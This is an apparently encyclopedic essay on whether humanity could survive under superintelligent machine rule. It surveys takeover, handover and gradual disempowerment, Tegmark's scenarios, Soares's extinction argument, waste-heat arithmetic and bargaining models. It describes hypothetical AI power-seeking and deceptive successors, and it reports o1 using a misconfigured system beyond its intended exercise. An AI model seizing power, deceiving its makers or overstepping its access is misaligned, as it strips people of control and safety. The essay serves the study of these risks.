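# Could humanity survive under machine intelligences that control the planet?

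## What would count as machine control, and what as human survival?

Whether humanity could survive under machine rule is a question in the study of existential risk, which examines how the human species could end or permanently lose its prospects. The premise is that machines far more capable than people hold power over the Earth. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), quotes an early answer from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected humans to fade away like aged parents while their machine offspring made their own way. Other writers expect slaughter, comfortable captivity or a golden age. Nobody has observed such a world, so the case for each answer rests on argument, calculation and analogy.

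The machines in question would be superintelligences, meaning AIs, or groups of AIs, that far exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task. None exists yet, but AI has moved towards that level quickly. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, illustrates the pace by citing chatbots in 2024 and a proof in 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Buterin writes that some people now expect a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that others think an AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away.

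How a superintelligence used power would depend on its goals. A misaligned AI has goals that depart seriously from what its makers intended. An indifferent AI has goals that give human life no weight, for or against. A misaligned AI may still care somewhat whether people live, and an AI can be indifferent without being misaligned if its makers wanted it to do one job and ignore everything else. Neither word implies hatred. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective or a reckless institution could cause a catastrophe without any malice in the machine.

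### Control of a planet

Machines would control the planet if they decided what happens to its energy, land, armed force and law, and if no human government, court, army or electorate could reverse their decisions. The second condition is the more important one, because people who delegate a decision and can take it back have not lost control of it. Software already flies aircraft, for example, but the pilot can switch it off. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which includes the same condition: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". That definition also covers situations far short of rule over a planet, such as an AI that copied itself onto hidden servers and did nothing else.

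*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writers on the subject never explain what control is. It defines control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals", and lists four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and its parts must not work against each other. A parliament that kept meeting under machine rule might satisfy only the first requirement. It could vote for a cleaner river but have no instruments to measure the water, no engineers, and no way to stop the factory upstream.

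Control also comes in levels, as Chin and colleagues point out, and it always belongs to someone in particular. People might choose their own homes, work and meals while having no say over what happens to the coastline, so any claim that people are in control needs to specify what they control. The same paper distinguishes losing control from losing it to a machine. If AI wrecked the food supply and the banks but did nothing more, people would lose a great deal of control, but no machine would be ruling them.

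One machine or several could control the planet. Tegmark links the number to the speed of AI progress. If one AI goes from below human level to far above it in days, it may overpower everyone before a rival appears, but progress over decades would give competitors time to catch up. Signal delay also limits how closely one machine could run the planet, since a message takes about 0.1 second to cross the Earth and come back. Tegmark estimates that this wait would feel like four months to a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second, so even a sole ruler would have to leave most decisions to local machines.

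### Three routes to machine rule

In a takeover, AIs seize effectively all power against the will of the people who made them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes rapid takeover as the conventional picture of AI catastrophe and attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, among others. The usual reasoning is that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an AI whose goals conflict with human interests has a reason to gather power first. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an AI would have this reason if it had such goals, but add that this does not show that every capable AI must seek power.

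A handover is a deliberate transfer of lasting control over civilisation from people to AIs that they trust. Teslo (2026), in the hostile account *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles count it among the better outcomes. One of them, who builds AI at a large laboratory, called it much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. A handover could be deliberate without everybody agreeing to it, and Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in. The AI companies' position is in dispute. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts a recent denial by the head of Anthropic that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, knows of no alternative that is less bad, except not building superintelligence.

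Gradual disempowerment is the piecemeal loss of human influence as AIs replace people in the economy, culture and government, without any seizure of power. It can happen without anyone intending it or any machine rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues gave the fullest early account of the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. It calls the loss "active" when AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, as they would in a takeover.

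Real events could mix the three. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, described a slow catastrophe in which greedy patterns of behaviour spread through a system and end in sudden breakdowns. Machines might or might not keep people alive, whether they seized power or were given it.

### Four meanings of survival

"Humanity survives" can mean at least four different things:

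- Some people are alive. A single living member of *Homo sapiens* is enough.
- A population can sustain itself, with births replacing deaths over many generations.
- People govern themselves, which includes being able to change the arrangements they live under.
- Something that descends from people, or carries on their values, continues. The candidates include altered humans, uploads (minds copied from the brain and run on a computer) and perhaps AIs themselves.

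A hypothetical case shows how widely the answers can differ. In 2150, machines run every mine, power station and army on Earth. The last 340 people live on an island in the North Atlantic, and the youngest is fifty-eight. They elect a council that shares out food and settles quarrels, and the machines have never overruled it. On the mainland, the machines write novels in a dozen human languages, look after injured animals and try their own disputes before juries. They learned all these practices from human records.

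Humanity has survived if survival means that people are still alive. A demographer will say that it has perhaps fifty years left, unless the machines have frozen embryos and choose to use them. People govern themselves locally, since the council really does run the island, but the council could do nothing if the machines decided to drain the harbour. Humanity may also live on in the machines if the novels and the juries express values that the machines hold. They may be only imitation, though, and a census of the island would not settle which. Two people could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether humanity survived in it, because they could mean different things by survival.

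### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki sort the worst outcomes into three endpoints. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Irreversible civilisational collapse leaves people alive, perhaps in large numbers, but permanently unable to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's course and has no realistic way to regain it, though people could still be numerous, healthy and rich. Each endpoint is an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential.

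A society that has not recovered after two hundred years may still recover later, so anyone who says it never will needs to explain what would permanently prevent recovery. Likewise, a century of machine rule counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have no way to regain control. Extinction needs a separate argument. Humans live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that destroyed every government and bank would still need some further mechanism to reach the last survivors.

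The paper states the relation between the endpoints in the notation of probability. If *E*<sub>bio</sub>, *E*<sub>civ</sub> and *E*<sub>agency</sub> stand for extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of agency, then existential catastrophe is the event that at least one of them happens:

*E* = *E*<sub>bio</sub> ∪ *E*<sub>civ</sub> ∪ *E*<sub>agency</sub>

Humanity escapes only by avoiding all three endpoints. The chance of that can't generally be found by multiplying the three separate chances, because the endpoints can overlap and share causes. Suppose, for illustration, that once a dangerous process has begun, people have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each endpoint. Multiplying gives 73 per cent, but the true chance of avoiding all three could be as low as 70 per cent, if the endpoints never coincide, or as high as 90 per cent, if they always do. Even a good estimate of the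 risk of extinction is therefore not enough to work out how likely people are to keep a future worth having.

These endpoints only partly match the four meanings of survival. Extinction means that nobody is alive, and disempowerment means that people no longer govern their common future. The islanders of 2150 are not extinct, but they have lost that future if they have no way to regain it. Their inability to have children is not an endpoint in the scheme. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the loss of reproduction separate from extinction because linking the two requires assumptions about biology and the remaining technology. They class extinction as existential because they explicitly assume it would destroy humanity's prospects, and they concede that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification. Collapse is an awkward category for machine rule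 because machines could keep every power station running on a planet where no group of people could any longer build or run one.

### Tegmark's twelve futures

The best-known list of possible outcomes is in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. He chose its twelve scenarios to span the range of possibilities, but he did not mean the list to be exhaustive and assigned no probabilities. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarized each in a sentence or two for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. The table sorts the scenarios by who holds control and whether people survive.

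| Scenario | Who holds control | Do people live? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Many superintelligences, which respect property rights | Yes, beside cyborgs and uploads |
| Benevolent Dictator | One superintelligence, openly | Yes, in comfort under strict rules |
| Egalitarian Utopia | People; there is no superintelligence | Yes, beside cyborgs and uploads |
| Gatekeeper | People, except that an AI blocks any new superintelligence | Yes |
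| Protector God | One superintelligence, in hiding | Yes, and many doubt that it exists |
| Enslaved God | The people who confine a superintelligence | Yes, well or badly depending on those people |
| Conquerors | One or more AIs | No; the AIs kill everyone |
| Descendants | AIs that replace humanity | No; people die out gently |
| Zookeeper | One superintelligence | Some, in captivity |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Yes |
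| Reversion | People, in a pre-technological society | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No; people destroy themselves by other means |

Five of the twelve scenarios fall outside the question because no machine rules in them: Egalitarian Utopia, Enslaved God, 1984, Reversion and Self-destruction. Gatekeeper is a borderline case. Its AI holds a veto that no human body can overturn, but only over one matter, and people run everything else. This AI is also indifferent by design, and Tegmark notes that it would not step in to prevent great suffering or even human extinction. Libertarian Utopia falls within the question despite its name. People there own land and live better than most do today, but nobody can challenge the AIs, and human property lasts only as long as the AIs respect it, which Tegmark doubts they would have any reason to do.

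In Tegmark's Conquerors scenario, AIs decide that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and kill them all by a method that people probably never understand. He compares people to elephants 100,000 years ago, which could not have foreseen rifles or the ivory trade. By his count, humans have since driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct. Humanity survives in none of the four ways unless the AIs happen to hold values that people would recognise as their own.

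In Descendants, humans also die out, but more gently. Every person receives a robotic child that learns from them, adopts their values and makes them proud, while a worldwide one-child policy shrinks the human population to nothing. Tegmark suggests the policy might be unnecessary if people with full and entertaining lives stopped having enough children anyway. The last generation considers itself the luckiest in history. Whether anything human survives depends entirely on the robotic children, and Tegmark raises the possibility that they only pretend to share their parents' values until the parents are gone.

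The ruling AI in Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario keeps at least a small breeding population of humans, for much the same reason that people keep pandas. It provides food, safety and enough variety to make the humans interesting to watch. Tegmark also describes how a friendly AI could lead to the same outcome. Its makers instruct it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, and it complies by confining them in a vast facility with virtual reality and recreational drugs, while it uses the rest of the planet for something else. The humans survive in the numbers requested but don't govern themselves, which the makers forgot to ask for.

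In the Benevolent Dictator scenario, a handover goes about as well as its supporters could hope. A single superintelligence with a subtle idea of human flourishing abolishes poverty and disease. It divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, religion, wilderness and pleasure, and people move freely between them. Everyone wears a device through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or execute them. The AI forbids weapons and rival superintelligences, and it limits how many children people have. People control much of their own lives but have no control over how society is governed. Most approve of this arrangement, and those who want a say in where society is going keep quiet because opposing the AI would be suicidal.

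In the Protector God scenario, the AI rules in secret. It steers events through small interventions that people take for luck, such as a stroke that kills a future dictator before he comes to power, or a useful invention that comes to someone in a dream. It allows some preventable suffering to avoid being discovered, and it keeps human technology well behind its own. People hold elections, argue and believe that they run the world. They still have self-government if that means the experience of deciding, but they lost it long ago if it depends on who could reverse whose decisions, and they have no reliable way of finding out.

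## Why might machines that do not care about people leave none alive?

In Tegmark's Conquerors scenario, machines kill everyone deliberately. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of AI, argues that everyone could die without any machine wishing people harm. In his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he says he thinks a superintelligence completely indifferent to people and all other life would destroy everything alive on Earth while pursuing something else. Many people instead expect such a machine to leave humanity alone, since it would have no reason to go out of its way to hurt anyone.

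His argument comes down to five premises:

1. The machine gives human life no weight.
2. More matter and energy would always help it to achieve its goals.
3. People live on matter and energy that the machine could use, including sunlight, the plants and animals they eat, and their own bodies.
4. The machine can take all of this for less than it would gain, and can take it in addition to the resources of space.
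5. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and removing the people is easier than guarding against the rival.

The first four are enough to conclude that people die because the machine uses up what they need to live. The fifth adds a separate motive, security, which could lead an indifferent machine to kill people even if it had no use for the Earth's resources.

The argument depends on both the machine's goals and its power. Its goals determine whether it cares about people and whether it always wants more, while its power determines whether it can strip a planet with little effort and whether a rival built by people could threaten it. People need food and sunlight whatever the machine's goals or power. The argument therefore does not apply to a strong machine that values people, or to an indifferent machine that is too weak to take what they need.

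### What the machine would gain

A machine might not always want more resources. One whose goal was to play the board game Go well could manage with one building full of computers, but one whose goal was to play perfectly could use every computer it could ever build, because the game has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions. Soares's argument covers goals like perfect play, and it is hard to say in advance how many of a superintelligence's goals would be like that.

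Soares quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak motive for killing people. By a rough calculation, the chemical energy in all human bodies equals about half a minute of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The rest of the living world holds more. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Burning every forest would therefore give a machine only a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunshine.

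Soares argues that a machine could harvest both the forests and the Sun, even though there is much more energy beyond Earth, because each source is worth harvesting if it yields more energy than it takes to collect. An early boost might also be worth more than its size suggests. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a machine that launched its probes slightly sooner would reach a few more of them.

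A machine could also end human life more simply, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. The Earth would then freeze, even if the machine meant people no harm. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the machine would lose very little energy by leaving a gap to let that light through. But a machine that did not care about people would have no reason to give up even that small amount.

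Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks the danger that "byproducts of rapid industrialization trash Earth's climate" is more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere. This danger depends on how much industry the machine runs on the Earth's surface, whether or not it wants anything that people have. The simplest by-product of that industry is heat.

### Thirteen doublings

Nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. A computer turns its electricity into heat directly, and a car heats its engine, its brakes and the air it pushes aside. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. Even clean energy produces heat. A fusion reactor would emit no carbon dioxide but would still warm its surroundings.

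Waste heat warms the Earth very little at present. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put humanity's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have emitted trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much.

Repeated doubling would change that quickly. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from world energy use of 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Twelve doublings would multiply energy use by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so during the thirteenth the planet's industry would start to produce more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

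The warming follows from a law of physics. A body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, the temperature measured from absolute zero in kelvins. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvins, or 15 °C. If *q* is the ratio of waste heat to absorbed sunlight, and if the atmosphere stays otherwise the same, the Earth warms until it radiates (1 + *q*) times as much as before. The rise in temperature is then

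Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *q*)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

When waste heat equals absorbed sunlight, *q* is 1. The fourth root of 2 is about 1.19, so the absolute temperature rises by 19 per cent, or 54 °C. That would bring the planet's average temperature to 69 °C.

People would be in danger well before then. Balbi and Lingam use three danger levels from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6 °C might make ecosystems collapse around the world. A rise of 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. A rise of around 42 °C could cause the planet to begin losing its water to space. The table shows how long growing energy use would take to cause each rise at different growth rates, assuming all the energy comes from sources such as nuclear fusion and machines use all of it on Earth.

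| Yearly growth in energy use | 6 °C warmer | 12 °C warmer | 42 °C warmer | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 315 years | 350 years | 420 years | 440 years |
| 10% | 66 years | 73 years | 88 years | 91 years |
| 30% | 24 years | 27 years | 32 years | 33 years |
| 100% | 9 years | 10 years | 12 years | 13 years |

Energy use has grown by close to 2 per cent a year on average since the start of the industrial age. Nachtrieb and Smith report that the electricity demand of AI has lately grown by about 15 per cent a year. They calculate that if all energy use grew at that rate, the Earth would be hot enough to boil water in 67 years, compared with 1,000 years at 1 per cent. Their calculation leaves out the natural greenhouse effect, so the true dates would be slightly earlier.

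The formula is crude but gives a reasonable estimate. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to the waste heat that other researchers projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave a warming of 0.36 °C, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in detailed climate simulations. It probably underestimates the warming because it ignores changes in the atmosphere that would add to it.

### Would the growth really continue?

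The physicist Thomas Murphy did a similar calculation in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) and drew the opposite lesson. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, he finds, waste heat would match sunlight in roughly 400 years. He uses this to show how absurd it is to extend past growth blindly, and he expects energy use to peak long before then, perhaps within decades. But his main reasons are that the human population will stop growing and that fossil fuels will run out. A machine economy would not need more people to grow, and it could run on sunlight or fusion.

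Other constraints might still slow the machines' growth. Nachtrieb and Smith mention more expensive energy, more efficient computers and a shortage of human-written text to train AI on. A shortage of text would hardly matter to machines that had already surpassed the people who wrote it. Efficiency might not help either, since a machine that always wants more could use whatever energy it saved for further computing. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, finds that the economy is too far from physical limits, such as the speed of light or the minimum energy of computation, for them to block such growth early on. Energy use could rise a thousandfold before waste heat warmed the planet by 12 °C, and machines could probably tolerate more heat than people can.

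The choice of energy source matters more. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would reach the planet anyway, and they add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, the added heat is at most about 30 per cent of the power collected. If perfectly black panels covered the Earth's entire surface, the warming would be about 27 °C, which is far too much for most people. Nobody could grow crops under the panels, so a solar-powered machine economy could ruin farming while the climate was still bearable.

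Machines could also move their industry off the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step if AI's demand for energy keeps growing, and note that companies already plan to put data centres in orbit. Heat released there escapes without warming the ground. So the Earth's fate would depend on whether the machines moved their industry before about the tenth doubling.

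Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth fit for people would delay a machine civilisation by something like a month rather than a year. A single AI with no rivals might easily accept that delay. If several AIs were fighting one another, none could risk waiting, because a lead of a few days might decide which of them got most of the solar system. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Another reader of Soares's essay points out that AIs could also settle their differences by dividing everything among themselves and leaving humanity out of the negotiations, so rivalry between them would not necessarily protect people.

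### The security motive

Soares's other reason is that people who had just built one superintelligence would know how to build another. Even if they were helpless against the first machine, their next one might not be. Soares argues that the ruling machine would find it easier to get rid of people than to make all its works safe against whatever they built next. In a footnote, he says he thinks getting rid of them would also be easier than guarding them, because they would be trying to outwit their guards.

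The problem with this argument is that a machine strong enough to take the Sun apart would have little reason to fear what people might build in secret. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips, a lot of electricity and a lot of time. A machine that controlled the planet would already own the chip factories and power stations, and people without them would be no closer to building a rival than people were in 1900. The machine could also forbid only the building of a rival, as Tegmark's Gatekeeper does. A commenter on Soares's essay adds that assigning several superintelligent guards to every living person would take little energy compared with what that person's body uses.

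A machine that gives people no weight could still have a security motive for removing them, even if watching them took few resources. Watching would have to take fewer resources than removal for the machine to prefer it, and it must continue for as long as people exist, whereas removal is done once. Disarming people is a better alternative than watching them, because it too is mostly done once. The security motive is strongest when the machine's hold on power is least secure. A machine that had just seized power, and could not yet be sure of finding every hidden laboratory, might decide differently from one that had ruled for a century.

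### War between well-disposed sides

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025) that a machine might attack people it feared even if it wished them well. His argument concerns a period in which each side could destroy the other. He criticizes Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tegmark and others for concentrating on machines that carry out their instructions in disastrous ways and neglecting the possibility that a machine might come to see humanity as a threat to its existence.

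Mossakowski and Grass (2026) explain in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* that Totschnig models this period as an assurance game, in which each player does best if both cooperate but does badly by cooperating alone. To illustrate how this can go wrong, suppose lasting peace is worth 10 to each side. A side that strikes first and disables the other gets 9, while its victim gets 0. If both strike, each gets 3.

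Let *p* be the probability that one side assigns to the other holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and striking is worth 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above 75 per cent. A side that is 70 per cent sure the other will hold back does slightly better by attacking, although it would much prefer peace. It also knows that the other side is making the same calculation, which is a reason to lower its estimate further.

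Totschnig concludes that trying to keep such a machine under control might cause the catastrophe that control was supposed to prevent. As Mossakowski and Grass report, he thinks humanity's best move would be to surrender first, provided there is at least a moderate chance that the machine has cooperative motives. With the numbers above, surrender is worth 10 if the machine has such motives and 0 if it does not, so surrender is better than a war worth 3 when the chance of cooperative motives is over 30 per cent.

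Mossakowski and Grass find this far too pessimistic. In the model, each side moves once and can only attack or surrender, whereas real parties can send signals, make small concessions and see how the other responds. This is a fair objection to advising surrender, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because signals take time and help only if the other side believes them.

Research on human wars suggests that this belief would be hard to establish. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* why two sides that would both lose by fighting do not strike a bargain. One obstacle is that they may disagree about who would win, and the abilities of AI systems are hard to measure. Another is that their relative strength may be changing. Suppose people and AIs are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would cost each side 10. If each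 side has an even chance of victory, each expects 40 from fighting, so an equal split suits both. But if the AIs' chance of victory will rise to 90 per cent by next year, they will then expect 80 from a war and accept no less in a new division, leaving people with at most 20. People who foresee this do better to fight at once, when they can expect 40, and AIs that anticipate such an attack have a reason to strike first.

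Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. He compares a conflict between people and far stronger systems to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side would lose so little by fighting that there would be nothing to bargain over. The war Totschnig describes is similarly limited, since it requires that each side be able to destroy the other. It would happen before machines securely control the planet, and it could determine how many people are alive when that control begins.

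### Wolves, bees and horses

The most serious objection to Soares comes from biology, where strength and indifference often do not lead to extermination. In the highlands of Ethiopia, wolves wander through herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, though they could easily catch them. One hypothesis is that the monkeys' presence helps the wolves find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away. People could probably wipe out bees, but they protect them because crops need pollinating. Species with nothing to offer each other often keep apart, as swimmers and jellyfish do, or ignore each other, as people ignore most plankton.

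Those who raise this objection add that greater power does not make killing more likely, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as extermination. A technology that could kill every jellyfish in the sea could presumably also keep them away from one swimmer. The objectors therefore ask why a superintelligence would choose extermination more often than other strong species do.

The answer depends on why the stronger species spares the weaker one. The wolves get rodents and people get pollination, and neither has a better way to get them. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the car arrived. Those that remain are alive mostly because some people are fond of them. He expects cattle to go the same way if laboratories learn to grow good meat. A machine that can build its own workers could replace people as farmers replaced horses with tractors.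 Economists would point out that a weak partner can still be worth trading with, but this is true only while the strong one cannot profitably replace it.

Mossakowski and Grass hope that people would have something else to offer, such as creativity, empathy or the capacity to surprise. They may be right, but a machine that could model human minds well enough to enjoy their surprises might be able to produce better ones itself. Even if it wanted surprises from real humans, it might need only a few thousand people.

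Avoidance is somewhat more likely to last once people are no longer useful, because it doesn't require the weaker side to be good for anything, but it does require room. Swimmers can leave jellyfish alone because they don't want to build on the open sea. People live on the same land and under the same sky that an expanding industry would use, and by the tenth doubling its heat would reach every part of the planet. Indifference is no safer. Farmers who cleared rainforest wiped out species they didn't hate. Plankton have mostly fared better because human activity has not yet transformed the whole ocean, but a machine economy a thousand times the size of today's would leave much less of the Earth untouched.

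The examples from nature show that a powerful, indifferent neighbour need not be deadly. They are good evidence about machines that have modest needs or settle elsewhere, but poor evidence about machines that have no use for people and keep expanding where people live, because the wolves and the beekeepers were never in that position.

### What the argument proves

Soares addresses only what would follow if a superintelligence were indifferent to people. He says repeatedly in his replies to critics that the claim that it would be indifferent needs a separate argument. Similarly, the heat calculation shows what would happen if machines kept doubling their energy use on Earth, but not that they would do so.

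After a warming of 12 °C, some people could still live near the poles, on high ground or in cooled buildings. The machines' expansion would kill the last of them only if it went much further, towards 42 °C or the loss of the Sun's light, and overwhelmed any shelters people had built. The rate of growth determines how soon this happens, and whether people have time to build shelters and the machines have time to move their industry elsewhere.

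The argument proves, then, that humanity would die out as a by-product of the machines' activity if the machines had full power over the Earth, expanded there so fast and so far that they left nothing people need, and gave human life no weight at all.

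## Could slight concern or a bargain keep people alive?

If a machine had to give up almost nothing to leave people alive, it might spare them out of slight concern, or in exchange for something small from somebody else. How little concern or how small an offer would be enough depends on what the machine would have to give up.

### What sparing people would cost

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the machines' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The machines would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. They would lose more by saving the oceans and wildlife as well than by moving people into shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce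 the loss to about a trillionth. Greenblatt warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed a similar loss of between a billionth and a trillionth.

A machine that spared people would lose resources almost entirely through delay, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of waiting puts about three more galaxies out of reach for ever, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe, as David Matolcsi reports in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). By waiting a month, the machine would therefore lose a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 60 billion. If a galaxy holds 100 billion stars, that is 25 billion stars, whereas letting people keep the Sun for ever would mean giving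 up one. In about two days of delay, it would lose a trillionth of the reachable universe.

Greenblatt's estimate of a one-month delay assumes that the machines could expand at full speed until they had enough factories to build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then carry on. If they instead left the Earth intact and built up their industry in space, he expects the delay would be under three years and probably under one.

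A simple model shows how little concern would be enough. Let everything the machine could ever reach be worth 1 to it, let human survival be worth *w*, and let *c* be the value it loses by sparing people. The machine ends up with 1 − *c* + *w* if it spares them and 1 if it doesn't, so it spares them whenever *w* is greater than *c*. If sparing them delays the machine by a month, *w* has to be more than one part in 60 billion. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so one part in 60 billion is about $1,700 a year from the entire human race.

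### Would a machine care a little?

Christiano begins his case for slight concern with how people behave. In the discussion of Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* (2023), he argues that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, not just about how useful or attractive they are. People kill cows for meat, but wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. He thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on whatever weak beings happened to exist. People also put effort into protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

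Evolution didn't select for such slight concern, but it uses too few resources for natural selection to remove it, and Christiano expects that AI training won't remove it either. Today's systems learn by imitating people, many of them kind, and companies then reward the systems for being considerate. A mind formed this way would probably have a jumble of motives, and the more motives it has, the better the chance that one of them favours people. Christiano objects to people who are nearly certain that machines' concern will be less than one part in a trillion, when the only intelligent species anyone has studied shows a million times as much. He doesn't claim that machines will certainly care.

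Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, could not track exactly who their relatives were, and understood others by imagining themselves in the same position. Machines have a different history. Christiano argues instead that if about ten separate things each pushed humans towards kindness, then kindness is probably not very hard to produce, and a mind with another history may have been shaped by other causes of it. He concedes that training that punished kindness for long enough would remove it.

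Yudkowsky more directly attacks the argument that superintelligences would spare Earth because doing so would take so few of their resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), published by MIRI, which Soares heads, he compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault would never miss the money, but that is no reason to expect him to send it to you. Yudkowsky adds that Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit if he wanted to, but his wanting to would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

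Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to people who claimed that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. It doesn't answer Christiano, who argues that the machine might want to spare people. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A machine that wanted people to live could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system.

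Yudkowsky also doesn't expect machines to leave the sunlight alone out of laziness. He cites o1, a model that OpenAI tested on a hacking exercise in 2024. The computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to start the computer, and had the computer print out the answer. Companies train AI to solve hard problems, he argues, and that training produces this kind of persistence. Even a lazy machine might build a hard-working one to save itself effort. If he is right, people can't count on the machine having modest needs, and their survival depends on its concern for them.

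### Concern of the wrong kind

A machine might care about people and still treat them in ways they would hate. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A machine with a slight preference for people getting what they want might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the morals of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, because they are the most numerous. Or it might upload everyone into a simulated world and never intervene, so that the first person to master the controls would be dictator until the stars went out.

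Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger. They argue that a machine's preferences would interfere with one another. People who love nature, for example, would still be tempted to remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. A machine that liked people might similarly want to change them before preserving them.

Christiano thinks this makes helping others sound harder than it is. Someone who wants to help a creature can ask it what it wants, and if it hates the plan, they can try something else. Respecting others usually includes letting them run their own lives, which doesn't require a complete theory of what is good for them. Soares answers that people can ruin their own lives when someone gives them power before they are wise enough to use it, as a teenager might by committing permanently to a foolish philosophy. Another participant in the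 discussion suggests that the machine could then give people no power.

Most of the supplement's examples are much better evidence that people would live badly than that they would die. Only the unguarded wishes would clearly end the species, though the nematode paradise might also have no room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a terrarium of happy humans is unlikely, but a machine could keep people alive in many more ways than it could keep them happy.

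A machine might also lose its slight concern for people after thinking harder about its values. One critic of Christiano expects to conclude, on reflection, that the minds that happened to exist in 2022 deserve no special weight over better ones that could exist instead. A machine that reached this conclusion would replace people with something it liked more, from a motive resembling kindness. Christiano doubts that people would reason themselves out of nearly all their concern for existing creatures, and thinks most people would doubt it too.

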